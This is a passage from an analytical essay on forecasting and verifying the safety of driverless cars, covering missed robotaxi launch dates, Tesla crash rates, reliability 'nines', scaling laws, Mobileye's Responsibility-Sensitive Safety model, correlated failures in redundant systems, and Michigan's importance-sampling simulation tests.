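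| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing the software, closed in 2022 | Nowhere |
| General Motors, 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022; GM stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 | At first, part of San Francisco late at night |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | First driverless rides for the public in January 2026; about 1,000 cars by October 2026 | At first, part of Austin |
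| Tesla, October 2025 | Robotaxis in 8 to 10 metro areas by the end of 2025 | Seven areas by July 2026 | Six without a safety driver, one with |
| Tesla, October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027 | Not yet due | |

Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) recorded the plan for 8 to 10 areas, including Nevada, Florida and Arizona. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported that the Florida service began in July 2026, while Phoenix and Las Vegas were still in preparation. Tesla made its newest promise on its October earnings call, which Lambert (2026) covered in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

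Google and General Motors each launched about three years late, and Tesla more than five. All three started on far fewer roads than their promises had suggested. None of these promises included a failure rate, and a company can launch at whatever rate it and its regulators will accept, so meeting a launch date would not have shown how safe the cars were.

Some of these dates may not have been honest forecasts. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that Tesla's shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings in July 2026, and a company valued that highly gains a lot from naming an early date. Before the Austin launch, Musk had called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", but a year later Tesla executives were explaining that regulation differs from city to city. Incentives can't fully explain the missed dates, though, because Ford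 and General Motors put billions of dollars into their programmes and still got the dates wrong.

### Tesla's driverless service by late 2026

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, using about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In early September Tesla announced a total of one million unsupervised miles (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026), and by the end of that month the total was nearly two million.

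Tesla's cars covered 558,000 driverless miles in their best week up to mid-October, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring, so they covered Tesla's entire total to September about every four days. Musk nevertheless wrote that the race "was never a real contest", in reply to a chart that covered only Austin and compared Tesla's latest week there with Waymo's average for April to June.

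Companies must report certain crashes of automated cars to NHTSA. Bloomberg counted 14 from Tesla's robotaxis in roughly the first eight months. Futurism's *Room For Improvement* cited an estimate that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by then, or one crash per 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for American drivers. That comparison probably makes the robotaxis look worse than they are, because Tesla bases its figures for human drivers partly on samples of police-reported crashes, and many low-speed bumps are never reported to the police.

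*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the NHTSA reports up to September 2026. Of these, 24 involved cars without a monitor, and one of the 24 put someone in hospital. Over nearly two million miles, 24 crashes is about one per 80,000 miles, with a margin of error of 40% by RAND's formula.

The driverless crash rate probably fell, unless late reports add many crashes to September. About 18 crashes occurred in roughly the first million miles and only six in roughly the second million. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Motorhead thinks the rate is getting worse because crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September, but the miles driven rose even faster.

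Crash counts also mix very different events. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's Turkish report, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, adds that four of these happened at about 5 mph or less while the car was in service without a driver, and that both injury crashes happened in faster test runs with a driver aboard.

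It isn't always clear whether the software or a person was driving. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was steering a Tesla robotaxi, three of them after Tesla had begun removing monitors. In four, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla still reported its driving system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no similar case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Anyone estimating the software's failure rate has to decide whether to count the collision as a failure, the earlier moment when the car got stuck, or neither.

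Other failures never appear in crash reports. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the number of cars at an estimated 1,000 and lists no crashes connected with the complaint.

Two million miles are far too few to put a useful limit on the death rate. Even with no deaths, they would only support an upper limit of about 150 per 100 million miles, about 140 times the human rate. At 558,000 miles a week, Tesla would need more than nine years to complete RAND's shortest test, though its mileage is growing fast.

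### Why a near-perfect ride misled people

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a friend at Google's self-driving project had taken him for a practically perfect drive through Palo Alto in about 2014. At the time, Karpathy thought the technology was very close.

A passenger can't distinguish a good driving system from a mediocre one on a short ride. A car that fails once per 100 miles will complete a 20-mile ride without a failure 82% of the time, and a car that fails once per 100 million miles will almost always complete it. The second car fails a million times less often, but one perfect ride gives a passenger hardly any reason to think they are in that car. Companies can also choose the route and the weather for a demonstration.

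Karpathy describes the work of making a system more reliable as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, and Karpathy claims that each takes about the same amount of work. Going from one failure per 100 miles to one per 100 million miles takes six more nines. Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gained two or three in five years, and at that pace six would take 10 to 15 years.

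Counting progress in nines of reliability explains why people who had seen impressive demonstrations expected driverless cars too soon, but it is much less useful for predicting when the cars will arrive. Karpathy was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained, and that doubt alone shifts the predicted date by five years. Nobody at a demonstration knows how many nines the car already has. It's also hard to say why every nine should take the same amount of work. If Koopman's heavy-tailed example is close to the truth, later nines should take far more.

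### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

Alyssa Vance made a similar argument in 2022, in an essay called *Humans are very reliable agents*. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, then at roughly the American death rate

100 million miles × 100 decisions per mile = 10 billion decisions per death

Human drivers seemed to reach ten nines of reliability (99.99999999%), about five orders of magnitude better than a very good neural network. Vance noted that the best models got about 99.9% of handwritten digits right on a standard test, and that the research group Redwood Research had reached about 99.997% in work on making a text generator reliable. Vance blamed the slow arrival of driverless cars mainly on this gap, because machine learning researchers usually measure average performance, while driving depends on performance in the worst cases.

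Vance called the numbers rough, but the exact count of decisions doesn't matter much. If drivers made ten decisions per mile instead of 100, they would still have nine nines of reliability.

A commenter raised a more serious objection, that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. They make many small decisions and can correct most of the bad ones with the next, as when a driver who drifts towards the edge of the lane steers back. If drivers get one decision in 10,000 wrong, they make a mistake every 100 miles, and they match Vance's figure if one mistake in a million is fatal. Other people's reactions, seat belts and road design also help keep that share low. Ten nines therefore describes the reliability of drivers, cars and roads together, and a network doesn't need ten nines on each decision to match it.

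The objection is right. Digit recognition is a poor comparison because a digit classifier gets one attempt at each image, while a car gets many chances to detect the same pedestrian.

Repeated looks at a hazard make a system less likely to miss it only if those looks are at least partly independent. Suppose a system has three chances to notice a pedestrian and misses each with a probability of 1%. It will miss all three once in a million times if the misses are independent, but once in a hundred if whatever caused the first miss also causes the other two. In Tempe, Uber's software had more than five seconds of sensor data on Elaine Herzberg and kept repeating the same kind of mistake. A person looking at a phone also loses several chances in a row. To count repeated looks in a safety argument, engineers would have to measure how often a system's errors persist, which they can't learn from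 its accuracy on single frames.

### Scaling laws for driving

Forecasters might hope to replace guesses about nines of reliability with a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the amount of data or computing power used to train it. Such curves have predicted the average error of language models well, and Waymo has looked for them in driving.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks of various sizes on about 450,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each network received five seconds of traffic history and had to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The score was cross-entropy loss, which is low if the network gave a high probability to what the road users actually did. For computing power C, the best loss followed the curve

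L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. L∞ is a floor that no amount of extra computing power would get below. To make the best use of ten times as much computing power, a developer should make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

Waymo's researchers then tested the networks in 30-second simulated scenes, in which some of the other road users could react to the car. The number of failures fell along a similar curve, which is encouraging because many earlier studies had found that better predictions didn't lead to better driving. But the count doesn't give a rate of dangerous failures. A scene counted as failed if the car caused a collision, but also if it got much further or less far along the route than the human driver had, for example by waiting too long at a junction. The researchers had also chosen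 the scenes to be interesting and varied, so the share that failed isn't the failure rate on ordinary roads.

*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that scaling laws held for a driving model "to some extents". In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a network trained to imitate drivers stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes, but a network trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer collisions in the same simulator. A forecast extrapolated from the imitation curve would have been too pessimistic about what a different training method could do.

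Even a curve that fit the average error perfectly wouldn't show when a system would reach a target for rare failures. Dangerous scenes are so rare in driving data that the average error could keep falling as predicted while the network improved only on ordinary traffic. The network could also learn to handle most dangerous scenes without visibly changing the average.

The floor causes another problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two systems both start at 100 failures per million miles, and that failures fall with the square root of computing power. The first system has no floor, while the second has a floor of one failure per million miles, from situations that more training of the same kind doesn't fix.

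| Computing power | Failures per million miles, no floor | Failures per million miles, with floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 32.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Over a hundredfold range of computing power, the two systems never differ by more than 9%, a gap that measurement noise could easily hide. In the last row of the table, the first system fails about as often as human drivers cause deaths, and the second fails about 100 times as often. Waymo's experiments covered somewhat more than a hundredfold range. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a floor improved their fits but couldn't tell whether it was real or came from their limited data. They also warned that the range was too narrow to establish a power law for the driving measures.

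A power law also does not fit easily with Karpathy's view that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. On the data curve that Zheng and colleagues fitted, cutting the average path error to a tenth takes about 200,000 times as much data. Developers could still add nines at a steady pace if their data and computing power grew fast enough, or if they kept finding better methods. A forecaster using a scaling law to predict a date therefore also has to predict future budgets, chips and methods.

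### Reasons to expect faster progress

Driverless cars have reached large-scale service despite the missed dates. When Vance wrote in 2022, Google's project had run for 13 years without a large-scale service. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metro areas and planned to enter 20 more cities that year, according to Fortune (2026). Brin's five-year forecast took eight years to come true, a forgivable error for a technology that barely existed at the time.

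Other kinds of AI have improved much faster than driverless cars. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance contrasted driverless cars with text and image generation, where progress had already been extremely rapid. Rapid progress in mathematics came later. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, in November 2024, models solved about 2% of them or fewer, and scores have improved greatly since.

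That pace doesn't transfer directly to driving, because progress from 2% to 90% can be extremely fast while progress from the sixth nine to the seventh remains slow. Even a score of 90% is only one nine. Benchmarks like this count how many problems a model solves, and a wrong answer does no harm, so a developer can publish a good score without knowing anything about failures that occur once in a hundred million attempts.

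Still, better general models should help driving. They can write software, search recordings for unusual scenes and build simulations, and a driving network that starts from a broader understanding of the world may need fewer examples of each rare situation. So forecasts made in late 2026 shouldn't simply add the old delays to every new date. The safest prediction from the record is that services will continue to spread, since companies can choose easier roads and keep remote staff. But the record of launch dates contains almost no evidence about how fast the rate of serious failures will fall.

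### What a reliable forecast would measure

A useful forecast would start with a target that outsiders could check, such as fewer than one serious injury per ten million miles, on named roads, in all the weather that occurs there, with no remote driving. "Full self-driving next year" specifies none of these. The forecast would also need the current failure rate under the same conditions and a record of how that rate had changed from one software version to the next.

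For crashes, this is possible now. Suppose a new version of Tesla's software cuts the crash rate from one per 80,000 miles to one per 160,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, testers would need about 36 crashes with the old version and 18 with the new, or about 3 million miles with each. At its October pace, Tesla's fleet could drive that in under six weeks per version, if the mix of roads stayed the same. After several versions, a forecaster could fit a trend, predict the next result and find out within months whether the prediction was accurate.

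The forecaster would also have to record how often remote staff helped, because a company can reduce crashes by having people step in more often. Recording what share of failures were of a type never seen before would help the forecaster judge whether the trend was likely to continue, because that share indicates how heavy the tail of rare failures is.

The same method is impractical for deaths. If the old version had the same death rate as human drivers, detecting that a new version had halved that rate would take about 3.3 billion miles of driving with each version. At the pace Waymo reached in the spring of 2026, that would take 16 years per version.

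## Mobileye's attempt to replace test miles with proof

In 2017 three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes chips and software for driver assistance, argued that developers should stop trying to prove safety by counting test miles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed proving mathematically that a car's planning module never causes a crash, so that only perception would need statistical testing.

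Mobileye's researchers objected to test miles with a calculation like RAND's but a much stricter target. They put the human death rate at one per million hours of driving, nearly four times the American figure, and thought society would accept machines only at one per billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, so 95% confidence would require 90 billion miles under the 3 / r rule. Changing even one line of planning code would require repeating the test.

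Mobileye's researchers also rejected simulated miles as evidence of safety. Engineers can check a simulator against the behaviour of one planner, but the next version may do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator doesn't model their reaction.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns that duty into formulas that determine who is responsible for a crash. They proved that a car that obeys the formulas is never responsible. They did not promise that it would never crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a highway can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

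### A safe following distance

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car speeds up until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
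- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply
- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

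Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m

which is about two seconds of driving. The answer depends heavily on the values chosen:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Rear car can guarantee only 3 m/s² | 59 m |
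| Front car may stop instantly | 65 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 73 m |

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is less than d. The rear car must then accelerate at no more than a during its response time, and afterwards brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was still d when the danger began, which is just enough for this response to prevent a collision. The same reasoning applies to each later dangerous situation. Since a crash can only happen in a dangerous situation, the rear car never hits the front one.

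Computers have since checked part of this reasoning. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) pointed out that the original proposal stated its rules in equations of motion rather than formal logic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then formalised the rules for motion along a lane in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and proved that they prevent collisions. It also translated the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof.

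### Right of way and hidden pedestrians

Keeping a safe distance is one of five rules. The others are not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid any crash that the car can avoid without causing another. For example, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. If every road user obeyed all five rules, there would be no collisions.

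The rules for pedestrians use the same kind of calculation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of someone standing in a residential street, who could move about 50 cm before stopping. A car must be able to stay out of the circle that person could reach. But if a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may assume that they will stay on the pavement.

Hidden pedestrians are harder to handle, because a car that allowed for every possibility would hardly move. With a half-second response and braking of 4 m/s², a car that had to stop for a child appearing five metres ahead could drive at only about 10 mph. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users move no faster than some reasonable limit, and in particular that a hidden pedestrian won't dart into its path. If a child does run out and the car can't stop in time, the car has still obeyed RSS's rules.

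Some crashes are nobody's fault under these definitions. Suppose a car on a highway swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind it has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance. The driver ahead broke the rules but wasn't in the crash.

RSS can be criticised for teaching cars to avoid blame instead of crashes. Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* replies that having right of way never permits a car to cause a collision, and that a car may even cross a solid line to escape one. This answers the criticism for the car's behaviour but not for its failure rate. The human rate of one death per million hours includes deaths that were someone else's fault, while the target of one per billion covers only crashes for which the car is responsible, so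 meeting that target would not bound the total death rate.

### What the proof assumes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. In the example, if the front car braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that did no more than the rules require would hit it at about 14 mph. Setting b_max very high would prevent this but require gaps so long that the car would obstruct traffic. They wanted regulators to choose the values.

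The engineering body IEEE has standardised part of that choice. Its standard 2846, published in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022) and later amended, sets out a minimum list of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. One example in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) is whether a model should allow for someone jumping into the road at any moment, or only for what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the working group for more than two years. Francesca Favaro of Waymo then took over as acting chair, according to IEEE (2022).

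Even if a standard gets companies to consider the same assumptions, other drivers may not comply with them. Developers still need to know how often someone brakes harder, or steps out faster, than the model allows. For a target of one death per billion hours, even very rare violations matter, and measuring how often they happen takes a great deal of driving data.

The proof also assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Uber's car first detected Elaine Herzberg in Tempe when she was about 110 metres away, and with the figures above, a car at that speed needs about 65 metres to stop. RSS would have required the car to brake in time, but only if its software had correctly tracked her position and movement. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that RSS can handle labels that keep changing, because the car can apply worst-case limits whatever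 the object is. This would have helped in Tempe only if the software had also stopped discarding her earlier positions.

In the San Francisco crash, RSS might not have helped even with perfect perception. It compares the car with one road user at a time, which keeps the calculation quick. A planner that relied only on these comparisons could have failed to account for the coming collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, as Cruise's did. None of the five rules covers what a car should do after it has hit someone.

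### Multiplying small failure rates

After proving the planner safe, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still had to deal with perception errors. They distinguished two dangerous kinds, in which the system either misses a hazard or brakes hard for one that isn't there. They proposed building three perception subsystems on different technologies and following the majority.

Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of error with a probability of at most p per hour. If errors are independent, two given subsystems make the same kind of error together with probability p². To allow for some correlation, the paper multiplies this by a constant c. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, so

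probability of a dangerous error per hour ≤ 6cp²

If c is 1, a target of one in a billion requires p to be about 1.3 in 100,000, or one error of each kind per 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore concluded that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough, instead of a billion. Engineers can also test updated software on the same recordings, because detecting a pedestrian, unlike steering towards one, doesn't change what the pedestrian does. But the recordings become a weaker test if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes.

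An example with two subsystems shows how much the joint error rate depends on independence. Suppose one subsystem uses cameras, the other uses radar and lidar, and the car misses a hazard only if both do. Each misses a hazard at a rate of 10^−4.5 per hour, or once every 32,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the joint rate is 10^−4.5 × 10^−4.5 = 10^−9, or one per billion hours. If 1% of each subsystem's failures are shared, the shared failures alone occur at a rate of 0.01 × 10^−4.5, or about 3 × 10^−7 per hour.

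| Share of failures in common | Hours per joint failure |
|---|---|
| None | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | 240 million |
| 0.1% | 31 million |
| 1% | 3.2 million |
| 10% | 320,000 |

A 1% overlap therefore makes the system more than 300 times worse. If every joint failure killed someone, the system would be slightly more dangerous than human drivers, who cause about one death per 3.7 million hours.

Multiplying hourly rates overstates the danger from independent failures, because two brief failures in the same hour rarely overlap. But this does not reduce shared failures, which happen together by definition.

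Testers can't realistically check that the overlap is small enough. Shared failures stay below one per billion hours only if no more than about one in 32,000 of a subsystem's failures is shared. At that rate, testers would have to observe about 32,000 failures of one subsystem to expect one shared failure. At one failure every 32,000 hours, that would take a billion hours, which is the test the method was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They added that the subjective arguments for independence were too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

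Weast's version of the calculation doesn't account for failures the subsystems share. It combines two subsystems that each fail once per 10,000 hours into a system that fails once per 100 million hours. If the subsystems shared 1% of their failures, the system would fail about once per million hours.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave reasons to expect little overlap. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect false ones. However, they gave no measurement of c, and a van hides a child from cameras, radar and lidar. Their reasons are less convincing for the networks that interpret the data than for the sensors, because if no training recording contains a person lying in the road, every network may fail to recognise one.

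### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence used handwritten software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported on 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student worked alone from the same specification for a simplified missile defence system, which had to analyse radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

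Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once in two of those cases.

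The overlap varied greatly between pairs of programs. One Irvine program failed in all 323 cases where a particular Virginia program failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for that program. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never in the same case as any Virginia program.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. One explanation they considered was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

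The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. Their programs also received identical inputs, whereas cameras and radar receive different signals, so failures should overlap less in a car. But Mobileye's method requires the overlap to be extremely small, and the experiment shows that developing systems separately doesn't ensure this.

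Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

### Mobileye's practice in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye tries to prevent shared failures by keeping its subsystems as separate as possible. It developed one set of test cars that drove on cameras alone and another that used only radar and lidar. Each subsystem builds its own complete picture of the surroundings and applies RSS to it. In Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Shashua, the chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The comparison holds for faults inside the phones, but both lose their connection if they share a network that goes down.

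Mobileye also uses different methods for the same task within each subsystem. For example, it detects vehicles both by their appearance and by comparing the views of several cameras. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* still says that validation needs only tens of thousands of hours of data instead of hundreds of millions, and Mobileye still multiplies the two subsystems' chances of missing an object. Neither page gives a figure for shared failures.

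Mobileye has also extended its voting scheme. Braking whenever any one of three sensors detects a hazard would triple the rate of unnecessary braking, Shashua said at a trade show in January 2025 (Driving Vision News, *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*). A majority vote avoids this but doesn't work for questions with many possible answers, such as where the lane is. For these, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz propose in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* using a primary system to locate the lane, a guardian to check its answer, and a fallback to take over if the guardian rejects it. A wrong answer gets through only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails with probability ε, the combined error is proportional to ε², but again only if the failures are independent.

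The company's overall safety target has changed more. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the complete system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and to eliminate unreasonable risks, with the company stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. The first requirement is far less strict than the thousandfold improvement proposed in 2017. It also covers the whole car, including the planner, so a regulator who wanted direct evidence would again have to count miles.

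Mobileye now trains its planner partly in simulation, where Shashua says it can run a billion hours overnight (TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*). This is consistent with the 2017 objection to simulation, which was about using it to prove safety, not to train. Mobileye is also developing a slower layer of software to interpret unusual scenes. If a police officer blocks a lane and signals to the car, the safety rules can keep the car from hitting the officer, but the car needs the slower layer to interpret the signal.

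In late 2025 Mobileye planned to remove safety drivers from its first American robotaxis in the first half of 2026. By June 2026, more than 100 Volkswagen vans with its system were in pilot programmes in the United States and Europe, according to TechTime. That month Mobileye announced that it would launch its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). It plans to start with about 100 cars and expand to about 17,000 within five years. Driving continuously, the initial fleet, which is the size RAND imagined, would take 12.5 years to complete the shortest test for deaths. The full fleet, also driving continuously, could complete it in about four weeks.

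## The Michigan experiments in faster rare-event testing

In 2017 Mobileye's researchers rejected simulated miles as evidence of safety. Henry Liu, Shuo Feng and other engineers at the University of Michigan have tried to make such evidence practical to gather and statistically sound. They surround the car under test with virtual cars that make dangerous moves far more often than real ones do, then correct the crash count for the extra danger.

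### The cost of plain simulation

Suppose a car crashes with probability p in each simulated run of a few hundred metres in realistic traffic. As with RAND's count of deaths, the precision of the estimate depends on how many crashes the tester sees, and it takes about 100 crashes to bring the typical random error down to 10%. If p is 10^−7, seeing that many crashes takes about a billion runs. At 13 seconds of driving per run, a computer that simulates traffic in real time would need about 400 years.

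A developer could spread the runs over thousands of computers, but would have to repeat them for each software version and each kind of road.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous events more often than they occur, then weighting the results back to their true frequency. Let x stand for everything random in a run, such as where the other cars start and every manoeuvre they make. Realistic traffic produces x with probability P(x), and the test traffic produces it with probability q(x). A crash in the test counts as a fraction of a crash, called its weight:

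W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

To estimate p, the tester adds up the weights of all the runs that crashed and divides by the total number of runs, n. The estimate is right on average, because a crash that the test traffic makes 10,000 times as common counts for one ten-thousandth as much. This requires the test traffic to be capable of producing every crash that realistic traffic could produce. The variance of the estimate is

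(1/n) × (Σ P(x)² / q(x) − p²)

where the sum covers every x that ends in a crash.

Suppose the test traffic makes every crash 10,000 times as frequent, which raises the crash probability from 10^−7 to 10^−3. Every weight is then 10^−4, and the sum is 10^−4 × 10^−7 = 10^−11. An error of 10% of p is 10^−8, so the variance has to be 10^−16, and the number of runs needed is n = 10^−11 / 10^−16 = 100,000. Those runs produce about 100 crashes, the same number that a billion runs of plain simulation would produce.

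The saving can disappear if the test traffic leaves one kind of crash as rare as it is on real roads. Suppose half the real risk comes from cars cutting in, which the test makes very frequent, and half from a type of crash that the test doesn't make more frequent. In 100,000 runs, the tester has a 99.5% chance of never seeing the second type. The tester would then report a crash probability of about 5 × 10^−8 with an apparent error of 10%, although the true figure is twice as high. In the other 0.5% of cases, a single crash with a weight of 1 would make the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repeats of the test, but a developer runs the test only once and would almost certainly get the figure that is too low.

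### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng call the underlying problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most of the data a developer collects contain little information about those events. This affects training as well as testing. Training repeatedly adjusts a network in a direction estimated from a batch of examples. Under some simplifying assumptions, if one example in a million is relevant, an estimate from all the examples has at least a million times the variance of one from only the relevant examples. The problem gets worse as the system gets safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from.

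Liu and Feng also argue that it isn't essential whether the distribution of dangerous events has a heavy tail. They are right when the goal is to measure a failure rate, because plain simulation needs a billion runs for a 10^−7 event whether it has one cause or thousands. But the tail matters a great deal for fixing failures, as Koopman's two imaginary systems show.

Importance sampling also has difficulty with large numbers of variables, as Liu and Feng explained in an earlier version of their paper. A run's weight is the product of one factor for each manoeuvre by each car. Ten cars choosing a manoeuvre every tenth of a second for 13 seconds make 1,300 choices. If the test altered each choice so slightly that the average squared factor was 1.01, the average squared weight would be 1.01^1300, or about 400,000. A few runs with huge weights would then dominate the estimate. If the test altered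 only ten choices, the average squared weight would be 1.01^10, or about 1.1. For this reason, most earlier uses of importance sampling for driving covered short, simple scenes.

### Training the background cars

The Michigan group's solution is to leave nearly all the traffic unchanged and alter one car's behavior at a few moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to select those moments.

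In their highway simulator, each background car chooses one of 33 actions every tenth of a second: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. It normally chooses each action about as often as real drivers did in recordings. At each dangerous moment, a formula identifies the car most likely to cause a crash and the manoeuvre most likely to do it. The network sets the probability that this car makes the manoeuvre, while the other cars drive normally.

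Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, penalizing it for each crash, and more heavily when the crash had a larger weight. Large weights make the estimate noisy, and the penalty pushes the network to avoid them by making the crashes that are more likely in real driving occur often in the test.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost every moment of driving is uninformative. "Dense" reinforcement learning discards the moments when nothing the background cars do could much affect the chance of a crash, and joins the remaining ones together. In a preliminary experiment, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the data. The network learned successfully from the rest, but never improved when trained on all the data.

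Feng and colleagues also found that when the network learned from traffic it controlled itself, the finished test underestimated the crash rate. If the network stopped producing some kind of crash, that kind of crash no longer appeared in its training data, and nothing corrected the omission. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate, unchanging rule that triggered the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

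### What the speed-up was measured against

Feng and colleagues counted how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. They tested simple driving models in simulation and a real Lincoln MKZ on two test tracks in Michigan. The MKZ ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and drove on an empty track while its computer received the positions of virtual cars by radio.

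| Test | Runs with realistic traffic | Runs with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km of three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| 4 km highway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Mcity urban track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

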